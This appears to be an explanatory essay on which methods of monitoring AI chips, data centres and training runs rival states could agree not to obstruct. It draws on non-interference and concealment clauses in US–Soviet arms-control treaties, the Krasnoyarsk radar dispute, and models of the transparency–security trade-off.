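# Which ways of monitoring AI development could states agree not to obstruct?

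## What does it mean to leave a monitoring method unimpeded?

Since 1972, several nuclear arms control treaties have included a promise not to obstruct the other side's monitoring. The promise covers the satellites, radars and other tools of its own that each party uses to watch the other, which the treaties call national technical means (NTM). A few researchers have suggested extending this promise to artificial intelligence. In a fuller version, two rivals, such as the United States and China, would list the ways of monitoring AI laboratories, data centres and chips that neither will obstruct. They would agree on the list before either has built AI strong enough to upset the balance between them.

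Behind the suggestion is a worry that a rival will build such AI in secret, which is shared by people who disagree sharply about the remedy. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the rapid growth of American and Chinese investment to AI's potential to amplify a state's power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an international halt to frontier development, but it starts from much the same premise, that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage and that others may resort to sabotage to prevent it.

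Each side can already see part of what the other is doing, though it is hard to tell from public sources how much. One civilian effort gives some idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combined building permits, company documents and satellite images to find large AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch found hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch identified the owners of far more chips, tracing 15.7 million to particular companies. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for big sites and used only open sources, so an intelligence service should be able to find more than 15%. Even so, a state could have an undisclosed facility that its rivals have not found.

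### What there is to watch

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Making one takes specialised chips, data centres to house them, a long computation called training, and people who know how to run it.

The chips depend on a few companies. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Developers install thousands of chips in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. A site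 with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts.

Training sets the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips would finish in a little over a day. Discussions of monitoring therefore often focus on large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

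Once training ends, the developer runs the finished model for its users. This is called inference, and it can use the same chips in the same building. With the methods of 2025, training required far more traffic between chips than inference did, but that difference is visible in the network cables, not on the roof. An observer also can't tell from the building who benefits. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which he uses to explain why AI is harder to monitor than missile silos. Models that reason at length while running have further blurred the line between training and inference, since they can gain new abilities without a new training run.

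Research staff are the least visible ingredient. Better algorithms let the same chips produce a more capable model, and a small team can find such algorithms without building anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware.

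A rival government has cause for alarm only about the minority of AI that is strategically significant, meaning it could shift the military or economic balance between states. AI that automates AI research belongs in this category even if it has no military use, because it could speed up all later AI development. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Barnett and Scher argue that this would lead to a very short breakout time (the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it begins to cheat), perhaps even for a state with few chips.

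A monitor watches chips, electricity and people and infers capability from them, because no instrument measures "strategic significance". Daley, who favours monitoring large training runs, calls their size "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

### Not interfering, not hiding, helping

Suppose one country's satellite takes infrared pictures of another's data centre to estimate how much heat it gives off. The watched country could blind the sensor with a laser or jam the satellite's radio link. A non-interference clause is a promise to do neither. It protects the monitoring tool but doesn't restrict what the watched country does with its own buildings.

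The country could therefore keep that promise and still build its next data centre underground, pumping the heat into a lake. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the ways to evade remote sensing. The satellite would still work, but it would record nothing of interest. To rule this out, states would have to promise separately not to use concealment measures, which are acts that hide an activity without touching the monitoring tool. Barnett and Scher pose a strong form of this promise as a research question, asking whether states could agree to ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

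A state can go further still and help the other side to monitor it. *The Closing Window* (2026) includes a proposal that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and exchange updates on the capabilities of their unreleased systems. Arms controllers call such steps cooperative measures. In the satellite example, the watched country would hand over the coordinates. The most ambitious version is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that its creators offer as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments pause frontier development together, admit inspectors to count chips, and open their AI research to view.

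Writers on AI tend not to distinguish between these promises, though they commit a government to very different things. Leaving satellites alone changes little for a state that had no plans to attack one. Giving up concealment limits where and how a state can build, including at military sites it would hide for reasons unrelated to AI. Helping a monitor can expose a great deal. Daley notes that a monitor trying to confirm the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories and network traffic, and could learn from them how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

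Strictly speaking, a state leaves a monitoring method unimpeded if it does not interfere with it, even if it hides its activities or refuses to help. A promise not to interfere is probably the easiest to obtain, but it is worth the least by itself, because a state that is free to hide its activities has little need to interfere. Some methods also cannot work without help. For example, a reporting device on a chip is useful only if someone agrees to install it. A useful list of protected methods would have to state, for each method, whether the parties promise only not to interfere or also not to hide their activities and to assist.

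### Checking a limit and giving warning

Much of the literature assumes that monitoring exists to enforce a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

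Checking a limit of this kind is demanding, because the monitor needs a yes-or-no answer about everything the other state does. Baker and colleagues divide the job into confirming that the state used its declared computing as claimed and establishing that it has no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. Judging by the Epoch figures, proving that nothing is hidden is the harder part for outside observers.

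Monitoring can also serve states that have not agreed to any limit but want to know early if the other side is pulling ahead. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", one that lets both sides continue development while making surprise less damaging. Daley's test case is an agreement that would require each side to declare any training run above a certain size and accept monitoring of it. A run of any size would be legal as long as it was not secret. Daley does not think this suits every rivalry. A government that expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly has good reason to keep its progress secret.

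Less precise evidence may be enough for warning. Three new halls and a power line at a known site are some evidence of a rival's plans, even if no one can tell how many operations its chips have performed. But the warning has to come in time. A system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Timing matters for limits too. In the model set out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a country has to respond to a secret advance shrinks as AI progresses, so deterring one takes more monitoring. At some point the monitoring can cost more than either side gains from cooperating.

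A list of protected monitoring methods could be useful whether or not states have agreed to limit what they build. An infrared image of an unfamiliar building is evidence of a possible breach if there is a limit, and a sign of expansion if there isn't. Because the list would only cover how states may monitor each other, they could agree on it while still arguing about limits, or without ever intending to set any. This is the main reason to negotiate it early. However, methods chosen to give warning of expansion may be too imprecise to check compliance with a numerical limit later.

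### The idea in writing on AI

The suggestion first appears in a brief remark by Wasil and colleagues, who in 2024 sorted ten verification methods by how much cooperation each requires. They observed that states can use satellites and other remote sensing without any agreement, but that commitments like those in START, the treaties that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, could make these methods more effective by "ensuring non-interference and facilitating data exchange". The remark combines a promise not to interfere with the tools and a promise to help, but they did not work out what either would mean for a data centre.

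In 2025, Barnett and Scher suggested that monitoring agreements could help stabilize a standoff in which AI powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Such a standoff is stable only if each country can detect and respond to a dangerous project before its rival can complete it. To improve visibility, they write, countries could "agree to allow each other certain monitoring abilities", and they cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. They add that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, since without them countries may be unable to trust that no hidden project exists. Barnett and Scher regard the standoff as dangerous and would prefer a negotiated halt, but they think early monitoring agreements would help with that too. They do not specify which abilities states should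 allow.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the closest thing to a legal text. One clause forbids interfering with another party's national technical means, and the next forbids deliberate concealment that impedes them. Both clauses follow the wording of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and neither names a monitoring method.

Later work has concentrated on the methods themselves. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and tabulated dozens of measures, from satellite surveillance to tamper-proof cameras. None of their categories was a promise not to obstruct such measures, but they had deliberately set legal questions aside, so the omission shows little beyond where technical attention has gone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western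 researchers, describes verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take further research and testing. Governments have agreed on less. The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but do not mention monitoring.

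As of early December 2026, there appears to be no list of protected methods for monitoring AI, in force or in draft. Borrowing the wording of older treaties would not supply one, because specialists already use its central term, "national technical means", differently. Scher and colleagues describe it as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. Wasil and colleagues include anything a state can do without the other's approval, such as using customs records, financial intelligence, electricity-grid data obtained through espionage, and whistleblowers. Two governments could therefore sign the same clause and later disagree about whether one of them had violated it by arresting an informant at an AI laboratory.

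## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to protect each other's surveillance?

Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls "national technical means", the phrase used in the treaties, a polite way of saying "spy satellites". By 1972 the two superpowers had been photographing each other from orbit for about ten years, and the Soviet Union had long since stopped objecting.

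### From grievance to habit

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its borders. The flight was clearly illegal, because a state controls the airspace above its territory. Three months later the United States recovered its first film from a Corona satellite, which had photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. No rule settled whether sovereignty extended as high as a satellite's orbit. Soviet diplomats argued that spying from space was as unlawful as spying from the air, and in 1962 they proposed a United Nations declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence on foreign territory.

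The Soviet Union dropped the demand in 1963. The usual explanation is that it had begun flying its own photographic satellites the year before and found them useful. The principles for outer space that the UN General Assembly adopted that December do not mention reconnaissance, and neither does the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Each side stopped complaining about the other's satellites and left them alone, though neither signed a document permitting them. This took some restraint, since the United States had nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles in the Pacific from 1964 and the Soviet Union was testing an interceptor by 1968.

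The habit mattered for arms control because Soviet leaders would not admit foreign inspectors. Formal talks on limiting strategic weapons began in November 1969, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty*, and ended with two agreements signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists both among the agreements that the parties checked using only satellites and, presumably, spies.

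The promise not to interfere with satellites was valuable in 1972 partly because the negotiators had mostly limited things that satellites could see. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build, so a satellite can count them. The Americans put the Soviet total at 1,618 land-based launchers, operational or under construction, against 1,054 of their own. The two delegations also agreed that a modernised silo could grow by no more than 10–15%, a change that photographs can show. Missiles on mobile launchers are much harder to count, so the American delegation wanted to ban them. It failed to get a ban and settled for a statement that the United States would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

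### The wording of 1972

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs, differing only in the name of the agreement.

The opening paragraph requires each party to use the national technical means at its disposal to check the other's compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". That condition allowed satellites, which both governments by then treated as lawful, but excluded aircraft that entered another country's airspace without permission.

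Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The promise covered only means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so monitoring had to be lawful to be protected. Another U-2 flight over Siberia would not have been protected, and neither government treated the clause as a reason not to arrest spies.

To be protected, a surveillance tool also had to be used to check compliance with the treaty. In practice this condition excluded little, because a satellite that photographs missile silos also photographs tank factories, and nobody can jam it over only one of them. But the condition makes the promise not to interfere depend on the limits in the same agreement. Two states that wanted early warning of each other's AI projects without limiting them could not simply copy the treaty's paragraph, because there would be no limits to check compliance with.

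The last paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", but it does not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The exemption spared both governments from redesigning their factories, but it also meant that whatever those practices hid in 1972 could stay hidden.

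The Americans worried about how much the exemption would allow. Six days before the signing, their delegation made a statement headed "Covered Facilities", which stressed the importance of Article V for the "fitting out or berthing" of submarines. They probably feared that the Soviet Union would extend its covers from the building halls to the docks, where satellites could count finished submarines. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union to the American reading.

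Both sides also expected accidents. The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission whose duties included discussing "unintended interference" with national technical means.

### A term that nobody defined

Neither agreement defines national technical means or lists any. The only clue to what the term covers is an agreed statement about radars. The parties promised not to deploy phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) above a certain size, except for those that the treaty's articles allowed and those that track objects in space or serve as national technical means. So the term had to include some radars as well as satellites.

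The texts do not explain why they omit a list, but the reasons are easy to guess. From a list, each side could have learned which sensors the other had, and perhaps which it lacked. A list would also have been awkward for Washington, which did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978. And it would have become outdated as the technology changed. In 1976 the United States launched a satellite that transmitted its pictures by radio instead of dropping capsules of film, as earlier ones had. The general term already covered the new satellite, but a list that specified film capsules might have needed an amendment.

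The drawback was that a government could not look up whether the promise protected, for example, a listening post in a third country or a new kind of sensor whose existence its owner would not admit. The drafters also left "interfere" and "deliberate concealment" undefined, and the parties later argued over whether encrypting the radio signals from a missile test counted as concealment. Both governments could tolerate this uncertainty because they knew they mainly wanted to protect their satellites, which had been flying for a decade and which each side depended on. No method of monitoring AI is as obvious a priority, and the candidates range from infrared cameras to reporting devices on chips.

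### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The best-known dispute under the ABM Treaty, which began in 1983, gives some idea of how much the 1972 clauses could do. The treaty forbade each side to defend its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence needs large radars, which take years to build, so they would be an early sign that a country was preparing one. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country and facing outward, another rule that a satellite could check. Radars in those positions can detect approaching missiles but are badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

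In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a very large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it an exception under the agreed statement.

*National Security Decision Directive 313*, the Reagan administration's 1988 instructions to its negotiators, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, sets out the American case that the radar was built for early warning rather than for tracking objects in space. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory towards the north-eastern frontier, 4,600 kilometres away. It was tilted to watch the horizon, as an early-warning radar must be, and it filled a major gap in the Soviet warning network. It resembled other radars that the Soviet side had described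 as early-warning radars. It would have been a poor space tracker, since satellites in medium and high orbits would seldom have crossed its view and other Soviet radars were better suited to the job. The directive presents only the American side, and it told the delegation to avoid technical discussions. Still, the argument about location and direction is hard to rebut, and anyone with a good satellite could confirm the facts behind it.

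The Soviet Union made some concessions without admitting a breach. It let a group of American congressmen visit the site in September 1987. According to the instructions, construction later slowed, and American officials visited a second disputed site, near Gomel, that December. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union demolish the buildings at Krasnoyarsk and blow up their foundations, and it told its delegation to say that no future strategic arms agreement was possible while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

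The monitoring worked, in that American satellites found the radar before it was operational, and there is no public evidence that the Soviet Union tried to blind them or hide the site. But six years passed between the first photographs and the Soviet admission, which probably owed more to Mikhail Gorbachev's change of foreign policy than to Article XII. The photographs showed where the radar was and which way it pointed, but not what it was for, which mattered because of the exception for space tracking. American officials faced the same difficulty when the Soviet Union proposed classifying radars by their physical features. The 1988 instructions rejected the proposal on the grounds that comparing features "as observed by NTM" would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defence or early warning. Data centres present the same difficulty, because their purpose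 is also invisible from outside.

### The clause in later treaties

Negotiators kept reusing the 1972 clause for almost forty years. The table lists the main treaties that contain it and their status in December 2026.

| Treaty | Parties | Bans interference | Bans concealment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Ended in June 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Expired in 1977 |
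| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | US, USSR | Yes | No | In force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | US, USSR | Yes | No | In force |
| SALT II (1979) | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (1990) | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states | Yes | Yes | Russia left in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
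| START I (1991) | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Open to all states | Yes | No | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | US, Russia | Yes | Yes | Expired in February 2026 |

The promise not to interfere hardly changed over this period, but the rules on concealment did. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, replaced the open-ended exemption for "current" practices with one that applied only to covers used in normal training, maintenance and operations in the areas where missiles were based. To help satellite monitoring, it also let the United States ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the sliding roofs over certain mobile missiles and display the launchers in the open. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped long-range weapons, banned concealment at test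 ranges but permitted it at missile bases, where missiles were counted through other procedures.

The larger change was that from 1987 the two countries also exchanged data and admitted each other's inspectors, including thirty Americans who lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Satellites were still necessary for verification. Baker finds no known major failure to detect a violation under the INF, START and New START systems, although a violation that nobody noticed would not be known.

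### Is the clause only for pairs of rivals?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The analysis, which came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The paper concludes that a multilateral AI treaty protecting national technical means would be novel and helpful.

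A multilateral non-interference clause would be helpful but not new. Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, binds all parties not to interfere with one another's "national or multinational technical means" and not to use concealment measures that impede them. In 2010, Krepon described it as the only non-nuclear treaty he knew of with such provisions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also has a non-interference clause, in Article IV, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Andersson Sundén and colleagues limit their claim to "the dataset", which may leave these treaties out or classify their clauses differently. Their count is therefore better evidence of how the database treats these clauses than of what multilateral negotiators have been willing to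 accept.

The 1972 wording protects only monitoring that is already lawful, so they overstate the case when they write that the clauses "legalized" surveillance.

The test-ban version had to satisfy many countries that owned no reconnaissance satellites. It forbids interference with both national monitoring tools and "elements of the verification regime", such as the treaty's shared network of monitoring stations. In return, it does not separately ban deliberate concealment, and it lets states protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with nuclear testing. The paragraph on lawful use also adds "respect for the sovereignty of States". A government that wanted to keep military sites out of view would find this easier to sign than the 1972 wording. It would also be easier to abuse, since the inspected state would often be the one claiming that a building had nothing to do with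 the treaty.

### What is still in force

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of its verification had stopped years earlier. On-site inspections ended during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian officials said they would respect the limits on weapons but would stop exchanging data and holding consultations. After that, each side had to rely almost entirely on its own satellites and other intelligence. Satellite monitoring probably outlasted the rest because a satellite keeps working unless someone attacks it, while inspectors need the host's permission for every visit. That durability is one reason to start with similar methods for AI.

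The expiry ended the treaty's limits on weapons and its promises not to interfere with surveillance or conceal weapons from it. The Council on Foreign Relations is most concerned about satellites that give early warning of a nuclear attack. If one of them stops working, analysts who suspect an attack no longer have a treaty commitment as a reason to doubt it.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, but "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Six days later Russian officials said that they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. By August the two governments were not discussing the subject at all, a source told the Russian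 newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization were still expressing regret that the proposal had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

Two older promises survive, however, in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. It repeats the 1972 wording on lawful use and non-interference, but does not ban concealment. It took effect on 11 December 1990 for five years, and renews for another five each time unless one side gives notice at least six months before the period ends. There is no sign that either side has done so. A Russian account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007),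 describes the treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions as still legally in force. The State Department's annual compliance report (2025), issued that April, has a section on the 1974 treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes an earlier edition in which American officials questioned whether Russia was giving notice of tests as the treaty requires, a complaint that makes sense only if the requirement still applies. If neither side gave notice by June 2025, the current period runs until December 2030, although either can withdraw sooner by citing its supreme interests.

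The United States and Russia have probably always had a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring since the treaty took effect, but how much that promise covers is less clear. The 1974 treaty protects national technical means used to check a limit on nuclear tests. These plainly include seismic sensors and satellites that photograph test sites, but a government could argue that they do not include a satellite designed only to watch missile bases. Krepon warned in 2010 that if treaties kept collapsing, monitoring satellites would be protected only by this treaty and two that Moscow might leave, the INF Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces. Both of those have since collapsed.

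A new promise not to interfere could be a political commitment rather than a treaty. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts favour such commitments to protect national technical means, even without limits on weapons, and notes that non-binding commitments may not need the Senate's approval. The 1972 promise came with limits on weapons, but a new one could be made alone. States might likewise agree on a list of protected ways to monitor AI without agreeing to limit AI itself.

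China is not a party to any of the bilateral treaties. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. A clause of this kind appears never to have been in force between China and the United States, the two countries that an AI agreement would most need to include.

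## When is a state better off letting itself be watched?

Monitoring that lets a rival check on a country's AI projects can also reveal the country's weaknesses. The country may still be better off allowing it. If it hides its projects, a frightened rival may race harder or attack, and the country will probably learn less about the rival's projects in return. Political scientists have worked out when states benefit from accepting monitoring in arms control, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

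### Why it is dangerous to prove compliance

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. Rivals could save much of that by agreeing not to build up their forces, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting the other side look.

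In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Let t be the chance that the watcher detects secret arming in a given period. A deal that relies on the watched state's cooperation is possible only if some level of openness satisfies

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max.

The watched state does better by cheating than by keeping the deal if transparency is below t_min. Above t_max, the watcher learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. The watched state foresees this and refuses to allow more than t_max, which is the most transparency it can safely accept.

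The lower bound comes from what a cheat stands to gain and lose. Suppose that an attempt to arm costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, and that success would improve the state's position by G. The expected gain is λG − k. The cheat loses its reward for complying, S, if the attempt succeeds (because everyone can then see the new weapons) or if it fails and the watcher notices. In simplified form, t_min is the value of t at which

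[λ + t(1 − λ)]S = λG − k.

With invented figures of G = 50, S = 10, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, t_min is one third. If the state could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the watcher would need an 87.5% chance of catching it. AI that automates AI research would probably raise the required chance too, because it would shorten breakout time.

The upper bound depends on what else the monitoring exposes. The deal has to be worth more than the sum of what the watcher could gain by attacking a state it can now see into and what the watched state could gain by shutting the monitors out and arming. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however quick and decisive the cheating. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. AI's power alone therefore doesn't make it impossible to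 control.

States can avoid the trade-off if they can already see enough without each other's help. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The 1972 agreements on missiles relied on satellites instead of inspections. A promise not to interfere preserves what each side can already see, which is one reason it is easier to accept than inspections.

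The model assumes the parties have agreed to limit something. If they only want warning of each other's progress, t_min becomes the point at which the warning is worth having. The upper bound remains, because a rival can exploit what it learns whether or not the parties have agreed to a limit. In the published model, only one state can arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and find that the main results still hold.

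### Missiles and palaces

The INF Treaty is an example of a workable range. Launchers could move the missiles at night, so satellites alone could not meet t_min. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors see American stealth technology and radar.

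In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators reduced what inspectors would learn. The Americans proposed to monitor a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought its risk of being caught was high enough. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections might embarrass their military but would hardly affect the balance of power.

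Coe and Vaynman argue that between 1990 and 2003, no level of inspection in Iraq could have satisfied the United States without endangering Saddam Hussein. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned about other concealed work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to go almost everywhere, including the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had helped to conceal it. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

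Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Postwar investigators thought that Saddam had also wanted Iran to be unsure whether Iraq had weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing recordings in which his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Even if Saddam had both motives, the refusals were poor evidence of cheating. A government that keeps inspectors out of an AI facility might also have reasons other than cheating.

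A state may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". A country that is behind in AI could refuse monitoring for the same reason.

### Where data centres fit

The room for a deal depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. In terms of the earlier model, a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike has a high t_min, because the watcher must look closely to tell them apart. A widely used technology has a low t_max, because a close look exposes so much else.

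| | Few other uses | Used throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or limited access |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

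Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of this table the "dead zone", and they put AI there in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that verifying limits on AI models would probably require a state to disclose its algorithms, its training data and how it plans to use the models. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An IAEA inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector of AI models might learn about many of the host's weapons and industries.

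This is an extrapolation, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons, which is roughly how they now describe AI. Their argument is also mainly about models and their uses, and data centres are easier to monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. This would take a serious effort, which in one scheme includes installing special hardware. Both conclusions could be right, since it may be feasible to check how much computing a site does but not what the results are for.

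States can also make a technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and civilian space rockets were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, which were easy to distinguish from civilian launch pads in satellite images. The superpowers had put them there to protect them from attack, but this also made arms control easier. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that running military AI on separate networks with distinct hardware could have a similar effect.

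Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A monitor who measured a training run closely could also learn which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even summary reports would reveal something. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival state could keep the reports and reanalyse them later with better AI, so the watched state has to guess what future systems will be able to extract.

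Better technology may therefore fail to make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about arms control in general. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears leaks provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain. The rival's domestic critics then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of leaks. These demands may have little technical basis. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

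Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else and let the watched state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory did part of this. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do the same for advanced computing when the monitor is a hostile state.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

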